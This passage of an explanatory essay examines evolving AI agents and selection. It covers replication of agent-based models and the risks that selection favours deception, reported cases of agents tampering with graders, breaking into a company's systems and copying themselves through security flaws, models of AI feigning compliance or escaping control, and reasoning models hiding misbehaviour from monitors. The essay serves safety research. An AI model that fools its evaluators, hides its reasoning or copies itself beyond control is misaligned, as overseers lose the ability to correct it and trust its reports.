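- A fine for flashing anywhere helped unrelated robots just as much, which would mean that penalising falsehood in particular wasn't what mattered.
- The fine helped relatives at least as much as unrelated robots.

The neutral runs would show which flashing patterns arise without selection. For each comparison, the researcher should decide beforehand how small an effect must be to count as no effect. A result that isn't statistically significant is only weak evidence against an effect if the data are still compatible with a large one.

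If the hypothesis fails, the most likely reason seems to be that the robots stop flashing. A fine makes false flashes unprofitable, but it gives an unrelated robot no reason to flash at the food, where it would still attract competitors. The information index would not reveal a lack of signals, because the version in the relatedness experiment leaves out moments when a robot sees no blue light. The index could therefore be close to 1 in a population that almost never signals. The comparison with blind robots would show that the lights had become useless.

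### Rebuilding the model and changing the agents

The last check is for someone else to rebuild the experiment. *Making Models Match* (Wilensky and Rand, 2007) noted that nobody but the original developer had replicated most agent-based models, apart from a few classics. When people do try, small details can greatly affect the results.

In *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) rebuilt a model in which each of 100 agents has a number as a tag and helps another agent if the difference between their tags is less than or equal to its own tolerance. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod had concluded from the original model that helping agents with similar tags could establish cooperation without reciprocity. With three chances to help per generation, agents helped about 74 per cent of the time in both versions. When Edmonds and Hales changed "less than or equal to" to "less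 than", helping fell to zero.

Under the original rule, even an agent with no tolerance had to help its exact copies. The populations consisted largely of such copies, so the rule forced them to cooperate. With every agent's tolerance fixed at zero, the rate of helping was still 75 per cent, but adding slight noise to the tags during copying cut it to 4 per cent. Settling tied scores at random also changed the result, raising the rate of helping from 4 to 43 per cent when agents had two chances to help per generation.

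Zúñiga Bolívar's rerun of the language-model tournament was more reassuring, because cooperative strategies again did well. Claims about particular companies' models have held up less well. Vallinder and Hughes found Claude the most cooperative of three models and GPT the least, whereas GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of Zúñiga Bolívar's four. The two studies used different games, so the newer models may not explain the change in ranking. Even two models from Google differed considerably. With the direct prompt and an even start, aggressive strategies took over in 2 per cent of runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

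If results vary this much between language models, they are unlikely to transfer intact from robots to language models. The direction of an effect seems more likely to transfer than its size, at least when the direction follows from the payoffs. For example, theory predicts that cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups, and the language-model strategies of Willis and colleagues became more selfish in large groups in all three games. Thresholds and speeds depend more on what the agents can do and how they mutate.

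Some concepts also need care when applied to a different kind of agent. Relatedness, for example, is measured relative to the population average. If every agent runs on the same language model, sharing that model doesn't make them clones with a relatedness of 1, because it adds nothing to their relatedness. Only similarities in what the agents inherit, such as their prompts, can count.

A direct test would keep the payoffs, grouping and copying rule the same and replace only the agents. The fishery experiment came close to this because it used both rule-based agents and language models. Rerunning its language-model societies without punishment would show whether punishment had the same effect on both kinds of agent.

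## Judging the risks

Experiments with evolving agents raise two separate safety questions. The first is what could go wrong with the experiment itself, and the second is whether its results point to risks in commercial AI systems, which companies already copy, modify and replace. For example, a robot simulation can be safe to run and still reveal a problem that matters elsewhere.

### When agents exploit the scoring

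Evolving agents often raise their scores in ways the designer didn't intend. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects stories of this from other researchers. In one, Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs in Avida from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, his software measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying themselves.

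Ofria then randomised the inputs. The programs evolved to only sometimes do the tasks that sped them up, so some fast programs passed the test by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking each lineage in the main environment and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors.

These programs deceived the test under the functional definition, because going still spread by making fast programs look slow. The worst possible outcome was a wrong result, but more capable agents can do real damage when they try to manipulate their scoring. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a capability evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 also helped break into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents weren't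 evolving, but if their grades had determined which of them were copied, selection would have favoured the ones that fooled the grader.

### Escape and reuse

The danger of self-copying code depends on what the code can reach. The machine-code programs of Jha and colleagues run inside a simulator and can read and write only the 64 bytes they share with a partner. A language-model agent with a command line and a network connection has no such barrier. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite one study in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and another in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws in other machines. An experiment that selects agents only by how many of their copies survive would directly reward that ability, so it needs the strictest isolation if its agents have tools.

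*Robot Evolution* (2021) points out that evolving robots could cause significant harm with only animal-level intelligence because they have bodies, and that many simple robots might achieve together what none could alone. Floreano and colleagues avoided most of this risk by evolving their robots in simulation and then loading a finished genome into hardware, which left the copying to people.

Evolved prompts are a less dramatic hazard, but they spread much more easily because anyone can paste them into another system. A company that wanted to cut its costs might adopt one of the terse prompts from Pilgrim and colleagues' market and lose accuracy, which that market didn't reward. A prompt that won contracts with false promises might keep producing them in a job where people rely on them. Reading a prompt before reusing it helps, but a reader might not guess that "Do not write a single word"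 can lead to arithmetic errors. Someone also has to test the prompt in the new setting, and on qualities that the original scoring ignored. A robot's controller is a list of connection strengths, so a reviewer can do little besides test it.

### Precautions

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose concrete rules for deployed systems, and most of them would suit experiments too. They would first ask whether a system contains a working evolutionary loop, by checking for five properties:

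- agents can copy themselves or start new instances
- prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- something changes them, such as rewriting or fine-tuning
- something selects among them, such as rewards, market performance or success at evading controls
- agents can act on the outside world, for example through a browser, a cloud account or a robot

Any experiment on evolution has heredity, variation and selection by design, so it is more useful to ask whether the agents copy themselves and what they can reach. Jha and colleagues' programs copy themselves but reach nothing outside the simulator. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents don't copy themselves, and they also reach nothing outside their simulator.

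For high-impact systems, Rana and Singh would require records of the lineage of prompts, memories, tools and other inherited parts. They would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves unsupervised. Agents would run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can affect, and each variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke. Independent logs would record risky uses of tools, and developers would test whether agents still accept shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. In an experiment where agents copy themselves and use tools, capping the number of copies with a program the agents can't modify would also be sensible.

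Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but their list consists of prohibitions and requirements. They give no figure for how many copies or generations are too many, or for how much testing a variant needs before release. They also don't discuss what researchers should publish.

A researcher who evolves an effective deceptive prompt must decide whether to publish it. Publishing it lets others check the result and build detectors, but also gives anyone a ready-made tool for deception. A sensible test is how much the prompt adds to what people could get by asking a model. The bidders in Ying and colleagues' experiment made false claims in most sessions before any revision, so a prompt that only produces false claims adds little, while one that reliably gets them past an auditor adds more. In that case, the researcher could publish the environment and the scores, and share the prompt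 only with people working on detection.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution is a danger even if nobody runs an experiment. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. The most influential AI agents are therefore likely to be selfish.

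"Selfish" here means behaviour that helps an agent or its kin spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Lions that kill the cubs of rival males are selfish in this sense, and an AI system that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job often is too.

Hendrycks supports the first premise by arguing that AI agents meet Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Agents will vary because companies, armies and individuals will want different ones. New versions resemble old ones because developers reuse designs, data and training environments even when they train a model from scratch. Some versions spread more than others, as popular products do. Hendrycks also expects competition to weaken human control, since companies that remove human checks will move faster than those that keep them. AI generations could be very short, which would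 leave time for a lot of selection.

These conditions are easy to meet. Web browsers, Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology, meet them without raising concerns about selfishness. Meeting the conditions shows that selection occurs, but the danger depends on what selection favours and how much it matters compared with deliberate design.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise. Hendrycks compares an agent told "never break the law" with one told only to avoid getting caught. The less constrained agent can do everything the other can, and can also break the law whenever that is profitable and safe. It should do better, so companies will copy it. But this is the problem of hidden defection again. Whether the less constrained agent does better depends on how often offenders get caught, how much they lose, and whether the agent judges those odds correctly. The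 robots in Floreano and colleagues' experiment evolved to use their lights to help or mislead others depending on which robots shared a colony and how the program chose parents. Selfishness is therefore likely in some environments, and Hendrycks needs to show that AI development is one of them.

Hendrycks accepts that altruism can evolve in limited situations, but argues that AI development doesn't provide them. This argument deserves to be taken seriously because several of the mechanisms that produce cooperation would lead AI agents to help one another but not people. For example, copies that share inherited instructions are related to each other but not to humans. Under Hendrycks's definition of selfishness, even a perfectly cooperative team of copies would be selfish if it spread at human expense.

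The argument also implies that one careful developer isn't enough, because less altruistic agents from elsewhere could outcompete the safe ones. To counter these risks, Hendrycks proposes designing agents' motivations carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that reward cooperation.

### Breeding or wild selection

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels gave a related warning in the journal *PNAS* in 2026 about "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment.

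Most of the experiments with language models are breeder scenarios, while Jha and colleagues' machine code is a sealed ecosystem. According to the news site Stuff, Müller and colleagues accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely, but they think an evolvable system could still escape. They also argue, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, that any imperfect control over reproduction will select for traits that get around it. If a filter blocks 99 per cent of unauthorised copies, the remaining 1 per cent will include the copies best at passing it, and their descendants may inherit that ability, which is much how Ofria's programs evolved.

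The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, had already replied to Hendrycks that AI development resembles breeding. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, whatever its temperament. By that standard AI is domesticated, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Dogs have met Lewontin's conditions throughout their history, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. Similarly, if developers discard deceitful or power-seeking models, those traits will be a disadvantage.

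Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't make AI safe. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that it would be very dangerous for AI systems to "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources. But they object to the claim that selfishness will arise while people still choose which systems to reproduce.

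They add that natural selection is a poor guide to how AI changes, because engineers redesign systems in large leaps and borrow ideas from competitors, whereas organisms mostly inherit small, undirected changes from their parents. Müller and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from a similar observation. According to Stuff, they think a language model could predict what it needs to replicate and survive, then find code that does it, without waiting for a lucky mutation. Both points can be right, because directed change makes AI less like a wild animal but could also bring dangerous abilities sooner.

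The hardest case for the breeding analogy is an agent that hides its faults from the breeder. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent must already be selfish to conceal its selfishness, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also say that for deceit to evolve in a truly Darwinian way, it would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

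This answer works against an agent that schemes to protect itself, but it doesn't cover functional deception. Ofria's programs had no selfish motive to hide, yet they evolved to fool a test meant to remove them. Ofria's selection against fast copying produced this deceit instead of keeping it from building up. In this respect, a breeder with a poor test can be worse off than one with no test. The analogy isn't exact, because Ofria's programs copied themselves and the test only culled them, but a developer who discards models based on a test creates the same selection pressure to fool it.

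In July 2026, *PNAS* published a commentary by Boudry and a reply to it. Boudry called the assessment of how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime "overstated", but the disagreement had narrowed by then. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he agrees with Müller and colleagues that the debate about AI risk needs more evolutionary thinking and focuses too much on when AI will reach human-level intelligence.

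Müller and colleagues reply that breeding can fail even while people remain in control, because people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare disasters. A system that passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure could still fail as often as about once in 3,300 uses, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With a million uses a day, that could mean 300 failures a day. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

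People also select for different traits in AI than in animals. Animal breeding left human control intact because even a cleverer dog is less intelligent than its owner. Selecting AI for cognitive ability may erode that control, argues the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues are less convincing on how to act under uncertainty. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage. They then conclude that the only acceptable course is to act according to the worst possible outcome. That principle is much stronger because it ignores what the measures cost. The declaration's wording is enough to justify cheap precautions, such as sandboxes and lineage records, even if Boudry is right that the danger isn't close.

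Heylighen (2026) gives a different reason not to worry in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Heylighen argues that organisms want to survive because natural selection eliminated those that didn't act to keep themselves alive, whereas language models have no such history and take their goals from users. This argument is reasonable for models that have never faced selection for survival, but it is much less reassuring for a population that does face it, since Heylighen attributes the drive to survive to such selection.

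### Why selection can favour capability and deception together

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a situation between breeding and selection in the wild. AI systems design their own successors, but people decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive, and the model treats that amount as the system's fitness.

Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, because a system might design worse successors, which might design worse ones still. To guarantee improvement, Harris assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever copies itself. The population's average fitness then approaches the highest value that any line of descent can reach.

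Now suppose a system's fitness is the sum of two parts:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deceiving evaluators

If the two parts also evolve independently, an agent gets the highest total by being both the most capable and the most successful at deception, so selection pushes the population towards both.

The simplest case leaves out redesign and lets every system only copy itself. Say that capability contributes 1 or 2 and deception contributes 0 or 0.5. A capable honest system then has a fitness of 2 and a capable deceptive one 2.5, so the deceptive type multiplies 1.25 times as fast. If all four types start out equally common, their shares change like this:

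| Generation | Capable, honest (2) | Capable, deceptive (2.5) | Less capable, honest (1) | Less capable, deceptive (1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 23% | 71% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | under 0.1% | 1% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

After ten generations, more than 99 per cent of the population is capable, but 90 per cent is deceptive. A developer who measured only capability would be pleased with this result. Systems don't have to give up usefulness to deceive, and human control over reproduction doesn't help, because people reward the deception.

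The result would change if deception interfered with capability. If deception lowered a capable system's contribution from 2 to 1.4, its total would be 1.9 and the honest type would win. Catching deception would also help. If evaluators gave no computing power to the systems they caught, capable deceptive systems would average less than 2 once evaluators caught more than a fifth of them.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, because there would be no human judge to deceive. In the example, this would remove the extra 0.5. Deceptive systems would stop spreading, but nothing would select against them, so they would remain half the population, as they were at the start. A developer would need to make this change early or remove the deceptive systems in some other way.

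Objective criteria must also measure the right thing. Harris notes that agents could still exploit flaws in the scoring, a problem known as reward hacking. Ofria's test involved no human judgement, yet programs evolved to fool it. Automating the evaluation is therefore not enough to prevent deception. The automated client in the Bidding Arena, for example, rewarded promises it couldn't check. Scoring agents on what they actually did reduces selection for deception.

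A population with nearly perfect average fitness may still be unsafe. Harris shows that if the harm from one bad system has no limit, a small chance of producing one can outweigh everything the others contribute. The model leaves out communication between systems, competition between lineages that respond to each other, and merging of code. Its results are best read as showing what could happen when people reward appearances.

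### When selection could favour helping people

Lo and Zhao ask when selection would favour AI that benefits humans. In their model, an "aligned" copy of an AI system uses some of its resources to serve people, while a "self-directed" copy uses all of its resources to replicate. A thriving human population may support more AI, but lineages that never helped share that benefit, so alignment spreads only if people favour the copies that helped.

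One way is through rescue. In each generation there is a probability *p* of a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, that hits every copy in a lineage at once. People then restore aligned copies with probability *s* and self-directed ones with probability 1 − *s*. Helping people works like insurance. It slows a lineage down in normal times, but a lineage that never helps could disappear in the first shock. Selection therefore favours lineages that mix the two behaviours. If people provide no rewards apart from rescue, the favoured share of aligned behaviour is:

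*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1)

Here *h* is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. If the formula gives a negative number, selection favours no alignment at all, and if it gives more than 1, selection favours full alignment. With a 2 per cent chance of a shock and a service that takes 5 per cent of a copy's resources, the results are:

| How accurately people choose whom to restore (*s*) | AI can't restore itself (*h* = 0) | AI has a fifth of people's capacity (*h* = 0.2) |
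|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 28% | 3% |
| 80% | 7% | 0% |

Copies in the model can earn rescue by helping, but helping matters less if people mistakenly rescue copies that didn't help or if copies can restore themselves. Much of the argument about breeding therefore depends on how well people can tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones and how much those systems still rely on people, both of which researchers could try to measure.

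Rewards in normal times can work better. If people also give the copies they favour a reward *B*, as a fraction of their normal output, selection favours full alignment when (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*. This is Hamilton's rule with accuracy in place of relatedness. At 80 per cent accuracy, a service that takes 5 per cent of a copy's resources requires a reward of at least 8.3 per cent of normal output.

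These conditions may not last. AI systems could get better at restoring themselves, or become so numerous that each gets too little human help. People could also become second-order free riders, who leave the checking to others but share in the benefits. Even where selection favours some alignment, it may be too little for the human population to survive. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, because nobody can yet estimate the parameters well.

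### Penalties that reward hiding

Lo and Zhao also examine direct control, in which people restrict the copying of systems they judge to be self-directed. In their example, compliance takes 10 per cent of a system's growth, pretending to comply takes 15 per cent and escaping human control takes 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge compliant and openly self-directed systems 10 per cent of the time, while pretence and escape always avoid the penalty. The table shows how fast each type grows, where 1 is the rate without any costs or penalties:

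| Reduction in growth for systems judged self-directed | Openly self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker penalty doesn't deter open self-direction. With a stronger one, compliant systems lose so much when evaluators misjudge them that pretending becomes the better option. By the same formulas, if evaluators' error rate were below about 5.6 per cent, no penalty would be strong enough to make pretending win. But if pretending became less burdensome than complying, pretenders would grow faster than compliant systems at any penalty, however accurate the evaluators were.

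Training individual models has produced a similar result. Lo and Zhao cite 2025 work in which Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping. This is only a parallel to selection, because no population was evolving, but the models could avoid the penalty by hiding what they did, just as offenders can avoid a fine that applies only to detected offences.

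Keeping at least one test for deception out of the rule that decides which agents are copied is a sensible precaution, so that no agent gains offspring by fooling that test. The protection is only partial, because a trick that evolves to fool a test used in the rule may also fool the one left out.
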